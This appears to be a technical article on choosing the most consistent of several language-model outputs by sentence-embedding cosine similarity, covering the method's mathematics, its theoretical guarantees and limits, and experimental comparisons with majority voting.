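# Choosing the most consistent of several generated texts by sentence-embedding similarity

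## How the most consistent text is chosen

Consensus selection picks one text from several that a language model has produced for the same prompt. A second program, a sentence-embedding model, turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The method then compares every pair of lists and returns the text whose list is closest, on average, to the others. It needs no reference answer or human rater, and it works on summaries, translations and explanations, where two texts almost never match word for word. People use it hoping that the chosen text will be better, and perhaps more accurate, than one picked at random.

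### Why one prompt gives many texts

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different continuations 20 tokens long.

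The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability. Two runs on the same prompt may then differ at the third word, and because each token becomes input for the next, that difference can affect the rest of the text. A text drawn this way is called a *sample*, and N is the number of samples. Random draws are the main source of variety, but Hydari and Iqbal note that on a hosted service, the way the provider batches requests and low-level numerical details can also shift the probabilities slightly before a token is drawn.

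The temperature setting controls how much the draws vary. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives a formula in which the decoder raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For example, suppose three candidate tokens have invented probabilities of .60, .30 and .10. These stay the same at t = 1, become about .78, .20 and .02 at t = 0.5, and become about .47, .33 and .19 at t = 2. As t approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Two other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than p.

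Neither changing the temperature nor drawing more samples adds knowledge. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) points out that temperature changes only how widely the samples range over the model's existing distribution. If the model puts most of its probability on a mistake, most of a hundred samples will contain that mistake.

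### Why counting identical answers fails

The obvious way to choose among several texts is to take a vote, a procedure called self-consistency or majority voting. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) did this for questions with short final answers in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to reason step by step, drew 40 samples, and returned the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5 percent with greedy decoding to 74.4 percent.

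Self-consistency depends on exact matches between answers. Wang and colleagues wrote that it applies only where the final answer comes from a fixed set, and that open text would need a good measure of whether two generations agree. Exact matching can fail even in mathematics, because 2/3 typed plainly and the same fraction in typesetting code are different strings. For that reason, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, had a language model grade their mathematics answers instead of comparing characters.

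Majority voting fails when the outputs are whole sentences. *Frustratingly Easy Model Ensemble for Abstractive Summarization* (Kobayashi, 2018) shows ten machine-written headlines for one news item about Interpol. One reads "interpol asks members to devise rules for policing" and another "interpol seeks rules for policing at global level". Seven of the ten have roughly this meaning, and the other three are about fugitives or legal notices. But no two headlines are identical, so each gets one vote and all ten tie. Voting on sentences needs a graded measure of similarity that gives two paraphrases nearly full credit for agreeing.

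### Sentence embeddings and cosine similarity

A sentence embedding supplies that measure. It is a vector, or ordered list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a trained neural network called an encoder assigns to a text. The numbers work like coordinates, and the encoder is trained to place texts of similar meaning near each other.

Which texts get similar embeddings depends on the encoder's training data. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) uses two common encoders: Sentence-BERT, which was trained on paraphrases and on sentence pairs labeled for whether one follows from the other, and E5, which was trained to distinguish matching texts from mismatched ones and is meant for search. According to *ConsistencyAI* (2025), embeddings of this kind capture what a sentence is about and are robust to word order and minor differences in phrasing. This robustness is an advantage over exact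 matching, but it also calls for some care, because a minor difference in phrasing, such as a different year or an added "not", can change the meaning.

To compare two vectors, the method takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions of the two lists and adding up the products. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. If a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, each vector has length 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = .96. Doubling a to (6, 8) doubles the numerator and the denominator, so the cosine stays at .96. *VecCISC* (2026) gives this insensitivity to length as the reason for preferring cosine, because the direction of an embedding carries the meaning and its length matters much less. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same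 direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Draw N samples from the language model for one prompt.
2. Run each sample through the encoder, which gives N vectors.
3. Normalise the vectors, that is, divide each by its own length so that all have length 1. The cosine of two vectors is then simply their dot product.
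4. Fill a table with N rows and N columns, where the entry in row i and column j is the cosine similarity of samples i and j. The diagonal holds only 1s, because each sample matches itself perfectly, and the two halves mirror each other. Four samples need 6 distinct comparisons, and 64 samples need 2,016.
5. Average each row without its diagonal entry. The result is the sample's *agreement score*: score(i) = the sum of cos(i, j) over all j other than i, divided by N − 1.
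6. Return the sample with the highest score.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, define their voting score in almost the same way, but divide by N where the formula above divides by N − 1. Mohamed and Hamdi (2026), in *A Self-Consistency-Based Reranking for Narrative Question Answering*, add up the similarities without dividing. Kobayashi includes each sample's similarity to itself. These differences don't change the order of the samples, because each one rescales every score by the same factor or adds the same constant to all of them.

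The sample with the highest agreement score is the *medoid*, the sample with the smallest total distance to the others, if distance is defined as 1 minus cosine similarity. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) explains that a method that must output text returns a medoid rather than the *centroid*, the average of all the vectors, because the centroid is a point in vector space with no corresponding response. Since consensus selection always returns one of the existing samples, its output cannot be better than the best sample or worse than the worst.

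The method also needs at least three samples. With only two, each text's score is its similarity to the other, which is the same for both, so they always tie.

Step 1 takes most of the compute, since generating N texts takes about N times as much as generating one. Jiang and colleagues report that their scoring takes between a few thousandths and a few percent of the time needed by methods in which the language model evaluates its own answers.

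### An invented example

Suppose a model produces four samples, s1 to s4, whose embeddings have the cosine similarities below. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | .92 | .88 | .60 | .80 |
| s2 | .92 | 1 | .90 | .62 | .81 |
| s3 | .88 | .90 | 1 | .58 | .79 |
| s4 | .60 | .62 | .58 | 1 | .60 |

The sum for s2 is .92 + .90 + .62 = 2.44, and a third of that is .81. This is the highest score in the last column, so the method returns s2. Keeping the diagonal, as Kobayashi's version does, would give scores of .85, .86, .84 and .70, and s2 would still have the highest.

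The first three samples are evidently close paraphrases, and the fourth differs from them. The method rejects s4 by a wide margin but barely separates the other three. Sample s2 scores only about 0.01 higher than s1, and a different encoder could easily reverse their order. This hardly matters if s1 and s2 really are paraphrases.

Even the sample least similar to the others, s4, affects the choice. Half of s2's lead over s1 comes from its slightly higher similarity to s4 (.62 against .60). One outlier among four does no harm here, but several could shift the choice toward texts like them. Jiang and colleagues found that outliers can undermine this method, particularly with weaker models. They therefore cluster the samples first and compute the scores only within the largest cluster. Ontalvilla and colleagues also find the largest cluster, and return the sample nearest to its centroid.

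### What the user has to choose

The number of samples varies widely. Mohamed and Hamdi draw 5 answers to each question about a story. *Agro-Consensus* (2025), which applies the average-cosine rule to answers about photographs of diseased crops, uses 21 candidates, one from greedy decoding and 20 from sampling. Jiang and colleagues draw 64, and Ontalvilla and colleagues try sizes from 4 to 256. More samples give a more stable estimate of where the model's answers concentrate, but the computation required grows in proportion.

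If the temperature is very low, the samples are nearly identical and choosing among them makes little difference. At a high temperature, the samples cover more possibilities, but *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) notes that more of them are completely wrong. Mohamed and Hamdi, Jiang and colleagues, and Ontalvilla and colleagues all use 0.7, while the crop-disease samples were generated at 1.0.

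Some providers no longer let users choose the sampling settings on some models. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) state that setting temperature, top-p or top-k can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes restrictions on the same kind of parameter for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. A user of such a model can still send the prompt many times, but has to accept the variety that the provider's settings produce.

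For the encoder, Jiang and colleagues and Mohamed and Hamdi use SimCSE, which is fairly light, while Ontalvilla and colleagues use larger and newer encoders from the Qwen and Gemma families. The internal vectors of the language model that wrote the texts can be used instead of a separate encoder. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* argues against this on the grounds that such a model is trained to continue text, so its vectors separate samples by surface form more than by meaning. When Ontalvilla and colleagues made the swap, results were usually slightly lower, often by no more than one or two points, so the practical loss may be small.

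The user decides which text to embed. For a summary, this is the whole text, but an answer to a mathematics problem may be a page of reasoning followed by a number, and the user can embed all of it or only the number. The choice affects accuracy because two samples can reach the same number through quite different reasoning. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) presents a related method that measures agreement around a weighted centre and embeds only final answers.

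### Where the method comes from

Kobayashi proposed selection by average similarity for news headlines in 2018, before the current generation of language models. He proved that it is linked to a standard way of estimating density, and it produced better headlines than the usual way of combining models. He took one headline from each of several separately trained models, ten in the main experiment, whereas later methods draw repeatedly from a single model. He also used cruder vectors, either averages of word embeddings or plain word counts.

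Majority voting over reasoning paths appeared in 2022 and became the standard for questions with short answers. In 2023, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues extended the idea to open text in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*. They put all the samples into one long prompt and ask the language model to pick the most consistent response. In one of their examples, the answer is a list of names, and no two samples give the same list. The model picks the list whose entries appear most often in the other samples.

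Universal Self-Consistency instructs a language model to choose the most consistent text. It needs no encoder, but the model has to read all the texts at once and, in effect, count how many agree. Chen and colleagues normally used 8 samples. With 16, accuracy on GSM8K fell, which they attributed to weak handling of long prompts and imperfect counting. Embeddings avoid that problem because the encoder processes each text separately. However, a user can easily change the instruction to ask for something other than the most consistent text, whereas an encoder's measure of similarity is fixed.

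### Central, good and true

Chen and colleagues compared two prompts for choosing among summaries of long government reports. They scored the chosen summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with one written by an expert. The score was 40.2 when the prompt asked for the most consistent summary and 42.4 when it asked for the most detailed one, so the most consistent summary was not the best available, at least by this measure.

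The agreement score measures how central the selected text is among the samples, as far as the encoder's similarity scores can be trusted. Experiments are needed to show whether a more central text is also more likely to be good by the task's standard, or to be true.

Researchers who want to measure both agreement and truth have to grade them separately. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) gives the same grading model two different instructions. One is to judge whether a response matches the known correct answer. The other is to judge whether it expresses the most common conclusion in the set, and includes the words "Ignore truthfulness". The two grades can differ. On mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues found that their method picked the same response as a majority vote more often than either method was right.

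Suppose the question in the invented example was why summer is warmer than winter. Samples s1, s2 and s3 make the common mistake of saying that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, and s4 correctly names the tilt of the Earth's axis. The cosines could be those in the table, and the method would then return s2, which is wrong.

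## What can be proved about the chosen text

In the summer example, the calculation worked as intended, but consensus selection returned a false answer because three of the four samples shared a mistake. Several mathematical results describe which text consensus selection finds and how its choice changes as N grows. These results concern where the chosen text lies among the model's samples, and each needs a further assumption to give any information about whether the text is correct.

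### The sample nearest the centroid

Let u₁, …, u_N be the embeddings of the N samples, each scaled to length 1, and let c be their centroid, (u₁ + … + u_N)/N. The dot product uᵢ·c is the average cosine similarity between sample i and all N samples, itself included. Multiplying by N turns the average into a sum. Subtracting the 1 that comes from comparing the sample with itself, and dividing by N − 1, gives the agreement score:

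score(i) = (N uᵢ·c − 1) / (N − 1)

N is the same for every sample, so the highest score belongs to the sample with the largest uᵢ·c. The squared distance from a sample to the centroid is

‖uᵢ − c‖² = 1 − 2uᵢ·c + ‖c‖²

Here too only uᵢ·c differs between samples, so the sample nearest the centroid is the one with the highest agreement score. It is also the medoid, if one measures the total squared distance to the other samples:

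Σⱼ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² = 2N − 2N uᵢ·c

The three rules therefore return the same sample, apart from ties. In the invented table of four samples, the distances to the centroid are about .34 for s1, .30 for s2, .36 for s3 and .64 for s4. Sample s2 is the nearest and also had the highest agreement score.

This equivalence saves computation. Comparing every pair of N samples takes on the order of N²d multiplications, where d is the number of entries in each vector. Using the centroid takes on the order of Nd operations, because a program adds up the vectors once and then takes N dot products. For 64 samples and vectors of 384 numbers, the dot products take 24,576 multiplications and the 2,016 pairwise comparisons take about 774,000, though a user with a few dozen samples will hardly notice the difference.

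*Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* gives the same two orders of computational complexity. With equal weights, its method is consensus selection applied to final answers. The paper lists the medoid and the equal-weight centroid as separate methods with slightly different accuracies, but it defines the medoid by squared distance, so the two should choose the same answer except on ties. The difference probably comes from ties or from a detail of the code.

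Squaring the distances can change which text is chosen. Suppose six embeddings lie on a circle: three at 0 degrees, one at 20 degrees and two at 60 degrees. The sample at 20 degrees has an agreement score of .87, against .79 for those at 0 degrees, so consensus selection returns it. With plain distances, the medoid is at 0 degrees, where half the samples are, and a majority vote would also choose 0 degrees. Consensus selection can thus return a text because it lies between two groups, even though it isn't the majority answer. A text that hedges between two answers might be chosen this way.

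### The densest region

Kobayashi's 2018 proof links the method to kernel density estimation, a standard way of estimating where data are concentrated. The estimator places a small hump, called a kernel, over each data point and adds up the humps. The total is highest where many points lie close together. For directions, statisticians often use the von Mises-Fisher kernel, a counterpart of the bell curve on a sphere:

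K(s, s′) = C(κ) exp(κ cos(s, s′))

The number κ sets how narrow the hump is, and the constant C(κ) makes the total probability 1. The estimated density p(s) at a sample s is the average of K(s, s′) over all samples s′.

Kobayashi replaces exp(x) with 1 + x, which is close to it when x is small. The density then becomes C(κ) times 1 plus κ times the average cosine similarity. Since κ is positive, the sample with the highest average similarity also maximises this approximate density. That part is exact. The only error comes from replacing the exponential. If y is the chosen sample and y* is the one with the highest density under the full kernel, then

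p(y*) − p(y) ≤ C(κ) κ² exp(κ) (σ² + μ²)

where μ is the largest average cosine that any sample has with the set, and σ² is the largest variance of those cosines. In the full proof, Kobayashi, in *Supplementary Materials of Frustratingly Easy Model Ensemble for Abstractive Summarization*, bounds the error in replacing exp(x) by exp(κ)x²/2. Averaging the squared cosines gives their variance plus their squared mean. The error can enter once at y* and once at y, which removes the factor of one half.

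For the news headlines, κ was 0.69 and the bound averaged 0.093. The actual loss of density was far smaller, about 0.0000002, and the simple rule picked the densest headline 96.36 percent of the time.

However, the approximation was good partly because the kernel was so wide. At κ = 0.69, a sample at right angles to a given text still adds half as much to its density as an exact copy does. A kernel this wide blurs separate groups together. In the example with six embeddings, it puts the highest density on the sample at 20 degrees, while a narrow kernel with κ = 20 puts it on the three at 0 degrees. Kobayashi notes that for large κ the estimate behaves almost like a majority vote. Consensus selection approximates the wide kernel, so the text it chooses is best understood as the middle of the samples, not necessarily part of the tightest cluster.

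The theorem holds for any set of vectors, whether the texts behind them are true or false.

### Expected utility and the limits of sampling

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, a technique that researchers in machine translation have used since the early 2000s, provides a different reason for preferring central texts. It chooses the output with the highest expected utility. The utility u(y, y′) measures how good output y would be if y′ were the right one. Ideally, one would average over the texts that people would write in response to the prompt, each weighted by its probability:

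u_h(y) = Σ u(y, y′) P_human(y′)

P_human is unknown, so in practice a program uses the language model's own distribution, P_model, and estimates the sum by averaging over N samples. If the utility is cosine similarity, this average ranks the samples in the same order as the agreement score. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, a 2024 paper, describes this decision as choosing the medoid.

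Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, showed that majority voting is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding in which the utility is 1 if two final answers match and 0 otherwise. They also classed Kobayashi's method as minimum Bayes risk decoding.

The texts that a program scores don't have to be the ones it compares them with. A user could draw a few careful candidates at a low temperature and score them against a larger, more representative set. Bertsch and colleagues also warn that the method inherits the biases of its similarity measure. When researchers used BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, the method favoured shorter sentences. With COMET, a neural measure of translation quality, it produced more errors in names and numbers, because COMET is not sensitive enough to them. This is a serious concern for anyone who wants accuracy, since names and numbers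 often determine whether a factual statement is true.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, worked out how fast the choice improves with more samples. They define regret as the utility of the best possible output minus the utility of the chosen one, both measured against P_human. They assume that the utility is a dot product of embeddings and lies between 0 and 1, which fits cosine similarity as long as no cosine is negative. With probability at least 1 − δ,

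regret ≤ 3 √(log(1/δ)/N) + (36/N) √(d log d) + 2 WD(P_human, P_model)

WD is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

The first two terms are sampling error. They shrink as N grows, the slower one in proportion to N^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many samples. The last term is the model's own error, which doesn't depend on N. Suppose people would always give the right answer to a question, but the model gives one particular wrong answer 80 percent of the time. Let texts have similarity 1 if they give the same answer and 0 if they don't. With many samples, the method almost always returns the wrong answer, and the regret is 1. The Wasserstein distance is .8 no matter how many samples are drawn.

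An imperfect similarity measure adds another error that sampling cannot remove. Ichihara and colleagues prove a version of the bound for a program that uses a stand-in for the true utility, and the difference between the two remains however large N becomes. In consensus selection, the encoder is the stand-in. If it gives nearly the same vector to a right answer and a wrong one, drawing more samples will not help the program tell them apart.

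The convergence rate is more useful than the bound. Regret cannot exceed 1, but for vectors of 384 numbers the bound's second term alone is above 1 until N reaches about 1,700, so the bound gives no information at the sample sizes people use. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the bound to be tight in general, and their simulations used only four dimensions.

They also compare the bound for minimum Bayes risk with a similar one for choosing the single most probable output, which amounts to counting identical texts. The bound for minimum Bayes risk is smaller when N is large enough, though a smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller error. With 384 dimensions, δ = .05 and unlimited training data, it becomes smaller at about 62,000 samples.

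### When the centre is the correct answer

*Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* claims in Proposition 1 that the probability of selecting the correct answer approaches 1 as the number of generated answers, N, grows. The proposition assumes that the answers' embeddings are independent draws from a distribution with mean ρc*. The vector c* has length 1 and points in the mean direction of the model's answers. The number ρ measures how concentrated the embeddings are. It is 1 if all answers have the same embedding and close to 0 if they scatter in all directions.

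With equal weights, the centroid of the samples approaches ρc* by the law of large numbers. Only the centroid's direction affects the ranking, so with enough samples the method chooses the answer closest to c*. The next line of the proof equates this answer with the correct one, but c* is the average direction of the model's answers, and no earlier step connects it to the truth. Proposition 1 therefore assumes that the correct answer lies nearest the mean direction. Without that assumption, it proves only that the method chooses the answer nearest that direction.

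Proposition 2 deals with a finite number of samples. It supposes that k of the N samples form a correct group and the rest form a wrong group. Both groups have the same concentration ρ, and an angle θ separates their mean directions. Define

Δ = ρ sin(θ/2) (2k − N)/N

If Δ is positive, which requires more than half the samples to be correct, then

probability of choosing a correct sample ≥ 1 − exp(−NΔ²/2)

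The proof projects all the vectors onto the line from one group's mean direction to the other's. The centroid's expected position on this line is a distance Δ from the midpoint, on the correct side. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent, bounded numbers differs from its expected value by at least a given amount, so it bounds the chance that the centroid is on the wrong side.

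With a concentration of 0.9, an angle of 60 degrees and 70 percent correct samples, Δ = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18. The lower bound on the success rate is then about 0.15 for 10 samples, 0.65 for 64 and 0.96 for 200. The bound for 10 samples is of little use. If 7 of the 10 are correct and a program can tell which ones give the same answer, counting picks the right group every time. The centroid's real success rate is probably much higher than 15 percent too, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for far more scatter than groups this tight would have.

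The number of samples the bound needs depends strongly on the angle. With everything else the same, reaching 95 percent takes 185 samples at 60 degrees and about 6,100 at 10 degrees. The angle may be small when two answers differ only in a date, since their embeddings may be very similar.

If most samples are wrong, Δ is negative. The authors state that the method then follows the majority and fails as voting does, but that Proposition 1 still holds for every k as N grows. These statements conflict if "correct" means true. If the groups in the example are swapped, so that 30 percent of samples are correct and 70 percent are wrong, the same argument shows that the centroid favours the wrong group with probability at least 0.96 for 200 samples, and that this probability approaches 1 with more. The probability of a correct choice therefore cannot approach 1. The two propositions are compatible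 only if "correct" in Proposition 1 means "closest to the model's average answer".

Proposition 2 assumes that the groups are equally tight, but correct answers might be phrased in more varied ways than wrong ones. Suppose 60 percent of samples are correct with a concentration of .6, and 40 percent are wrong with a concentration of .95. Each group's pull on the centroid is its share times its concentration, which is .36 for the correct group and .38 for the wrong one. The centroid then leans towards the wrong group, even though most samples are right. The proof also assumes that a centroid on the correct side leads to a correct choice. This is likely when the groups are tight and far apart, but a stray sample from the wrong group can still be the nearest to the centroid.

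The method has an advantage over exact matching. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital, and 25 percent of its answers are "Canberra", 20 percent are "It's Canberra", 15 percent are "Canberra ACT" and 40 percent are "Sydney". Counting identical strings gives "Sydney", although 60 percent of the answers are right. If the encoder places the three correct forms close together, the centroid will lean towards Canberra. The correct group may not need a majority. In one physics example from the paper, three of seven answers were correct and the four wrong ones fell into three separate groups, yet a correct answer was the nearest to the centroid. Proposition 2 doesn't cover this case because it applies only to two groups, but the result makes sense geometrically because scattered mistakes pull the centroid in different directions.

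### Why more samples can hurt

People often justify voting with the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) gives it in its usual form. If there are two possible answers, and each of N independent voters is right with probability p > 1/2, the chance that a majority is right is

Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N−k), summed over every k greater than N/2

and it approaches 1 as N grows. Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of N, and N is odd. If p is below 1/2, the same sum approaches 0.

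The formula applies to a simple case of consensus selection in which the N samples give only two answers, texts with the same answer have the same embedding, and the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of r < 1. If k samples give the first answer, its agreement score exceeds that of the second by (2k − N)(1 − r)/(N − 1). This is positive exactly when k is more than half of N, so consensus selection returns the majority answer.

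Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time on 60 percent of questions and 20 percent of the time on the rest. A single sample is right with probability .6 × .9 + .4 × .2 = .62. With more samples, accuracy changes as follows.

| Samples per question | Right on the easier 60% | Right on the harder 40% | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 20.0% | 62.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 10.4% | 62.5% |
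| 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 61.8% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 2.0% | 60.7% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Voting over many samples makes a correct answer nearly certain on a question where one sample is right 90 percent of the time, but it also removes the 20 percent chance of getting a harder question right. Three samples do slightly better than one. Adding more loses more than it gains, and a very large number of samples does worse than a single one.

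Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found this rise and fall in experiments with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions, and they correctly explained it by the mix of easy and hard questions. Their theorem as printed implies that accuracy only increases in the example above, but the table shows that it rises and then falls. Their separate formula for the best number of samples gives 2.4, close to the actual peak at 3.

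Whether voting helps generally depends on how accuracy varies across questions, not just on its average. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) proves that for two possible answers, accuracy with unlimited votes equals the share of questions on which a single sample is right more than half the time, plus half the share on which it is right exactly half the time. A model that is always right on 62 percent of questions and always wrong on the rest therefore gains nothing from voting, while a model with a 62 percent chance of being right on each question would get all of them right with unlimited votes. Sampling each question only once cannot distinguish these two models.

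Two samples per question give more information, if the user has questions with known answers. Liu shows that three votes are certain to beat one if average accuracy is above one half and pairs with exactly one correct answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. In the 62 percent example, 23.6 percent of pairs have one correct answer and 26.2 percent have none, so the test cannot rule out that three votes would hurt, although they actually help slightly. In two experimental settings that met the condition, three votes raised accuracy by 3.2 and 4.7 percentage points.

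Liu's experiments also show why a less accurate model may gain more from voting. When Llama 3.1-8B judged whether two questions were duplicates, raising its temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 made single answers less accurate. Voting among five answers lowered accuracy by 0.06 points at the lower temperature but raised it by 2.57 points at the higher one, because more of the errors were random.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a measured case of the harm. A language model repeatedly judged whether pieces of coding work met given criteria. For 19.8 percent of the criteria, it was right in fewer than half of nine attempts. Accuracy on those criteria fell from 10.5 percent with one vote to 4.4 percent with five and 0.0 percent with nine. The final zero was guaranteed because the researchers selected criteria that most of the nine attempts got wrong.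 The full set of criteria provides better evidence. Accuracy on that set also fell as votes were added, after first rising.

### The Six Sigma Agent's guarantee

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) uses the binomial formula to promise extremely reliable results. The name refers to a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million. The system splits a task into small steps and has language models attempt each step five times. It embeds the outputs, groups those with a cosine similarity of at least .85, and takes the largest group. A language model then picks the best output from that group. If the vote is too close, the system draws more samples, up to 13.

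If each attempt is wrong 5 percent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that at least three of five are wrong is 0.116 percent. For 13 attempts, the paper gives an error rate of 3.4 per million, but the formula gives about 1 per million. It argues that grouping by embeddings preserves this guarantee because the largest group still wins by majority vote.

The argument requires the samples to be independent, and the 62 percent example shows why a user shouldn't assume they are. Across all questions in that example, the correctness of two samples for the same question has a correlation of .50, because both tend to be right on the easier questions and wrong on the harder ones. This can happen even though the samples may be independent once the question is fixed. An average error rate of 5 percent can likewise include steps on which the model nearly always fails. If it fails every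 time on 1 percent of steps, no number of votes will bring the error rate below 10,000 per million.

Patel and colleagues do consider correlated errors. Their formula for the error rate is (1 − ρ) times the independent error rate plus ρ times the error rate of one attempt, where ρ is now the correlation between errors. They report a correlation of about .08 when the attempts come from different model families. With 5 percent error per attempt, the formula gives an error rate of about 0.4 percent, or 4,000 per million, which is more than a thousand times their target.

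They nevertheless conclude, because of an algebra mistake, that the system can tolerate a correlation of up to about .99. Solving their formula correctly for 13 attempts gives a maximum of about .00005.

Stopping early can also let a wrong answer through, even if errors are independent. The system stops sampling and accepts an answer when at least four of the first five outputs agree. At 5 percent error per attempt, at least four of the five are wrong about 30 times per million. If those wrong outputs match, the system never draws the extra samples that might have corrected them.

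The binomial formula counts correct and incorrect outputs, but the system counts groups of similar embeddings. The guarantee carries over only if no group mixes correct and incorrect outputs and all correct outputs are in the same group. "$5M" and "$5,000,000" should be grouped together, as intended, but two invoices that differ by one digit should not. A similarity threshold of .85 doesn't ensure either. If right and wrong amounts fall into one group, the vote cannot separate them, and the result depends on the language model that makes the final selection.

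Patel and colleagues calculated the reported defect rates from the binomial formula, which assumes that errors are independent. The rates therefore don't test that assumption, as a count of actual errors would have. Patel and colleagues do concede that voting cannot correct systematic errors that all the models share.

### The limit set by the samples

For any model and encoder, if none of the samples is correct, the output is wrong, because the output is always one of the samples. Suppose each sample has a 5 percent chance of being correct, independently of the others. Then 10 samples contain no correct answer about 60 percent of the time, and 64 samples about 4 percent of the time. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is correct. But if the correct answers remain a small minority with similar meanings, and the mistakes form a larger group whose meanings are just as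 similar, the method will tend to choose a mistake.

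## Experiments on questions with checkable answers

To measure how often the most central sample is correct, most researchers have used mathematics problems, exam questions and short programs, because the answers can be checked with an answer key or automatic tests.

A fair experiment gives every selection method the same samples, so that differences in accuracy come from how each method chooses and not from luck in sampling. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) uses the same four samples per problem for every method. A method should at least beat the random-sample baseline, which is the expected accuracy of one sample picked at random. Greedy decoding is a more practical comparison, because it needs only one generation and is what many users would otherwise use.

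### Embedding-Based Agreement

Ontalvilla and colleagues report the most detailed results, for a method they call Embedding-Based Agreement. It adds a clustering step to consensus selection. Each sample starts as its own cluster, and the program repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are closest on average, by cosine distance, until only one cluster is left. It then decides which stage of the merging to use. For each sample, let a be the average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The sample's silhouette is

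(b − a) / max(a, b)

which is near 1 if its cluster is tight and far from the others. The program keeps the division with the highest average silhouette, takes the largest cluster, and returns the sample nearest that cluster's centroid. Silhouettes need at least two clusters, so the program has to split the samples even if they all agree.

The researchers drew 512 samples for each prompt. For each n from 4 to 256, they took 50 random sets of n samples from this pool, applied the method to each set and averaged the results. The texts came from Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-8B, two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, and from the larger Llama 70B and Qwen 32B. The main encoder, Qwen-Embedding-8B, is about the same size as the two smaller generators.

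On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a random sample from Llama 8B is right 52.8 percent of the time. Embedding-Based Agreement on whole solutions raises this to 57.6 percent with 4 samples, 61.9 with 16 and 63.9 with 256. Most of the gain comes from the first few dozen samples. The paper's text mentions gains of up to 17 points in mathematics, but the largest gain in its results for whole solutions is 11.6. The closest result is a 16.4-point gain from embedding only the final answers.

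The next table compares whole solutions, final answers alone, and majority voting on the final answers. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model | n | Random sample | Whole solutions | Final answers only | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 256 | 52.8 | 63.9 | 69.2 | 71.9 |
| Llama 70B | 256 | 70.0 | 78.8 | 81.5 | 81.7 |
| Qwen 8B | 128 | 84.5 | 89.7 | 90.6 | 91.2 |
| Qwen 32B | 128 | 86.6 | 91.6 | 93.0 | 93.2 |

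Majority voting does best for all four models. Embedding whole solutions gives 58 percent of voting's gain for Llama 8B and about three quarters of it for the others. If a program can extract a final answer, counting answers is therefore the better choice for a user with many samples. Embeddings have an advantage with very few samples. With four, embedding the final answers scores 60.1 percent for Llama 8B, against 58.2 for voting, probably because votes among four samples often tie and similarity breaks ties better than chance. By 16 samples, voting is ahead for both 8B models.

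Differences of about a point are not very reliable. The standard deviations, mostly between 0.5 and 1.5 points, measure how much the results vary between sets of samples on the same problems, but not how much they would change with different problems. At n = 256 they also understate the variation between sets, because two sets of 256 drawn from a pool of 512 share about half their members. In addition, the language model that graded the solutions matched human labels on only 95.5 percent of 200 test cases.

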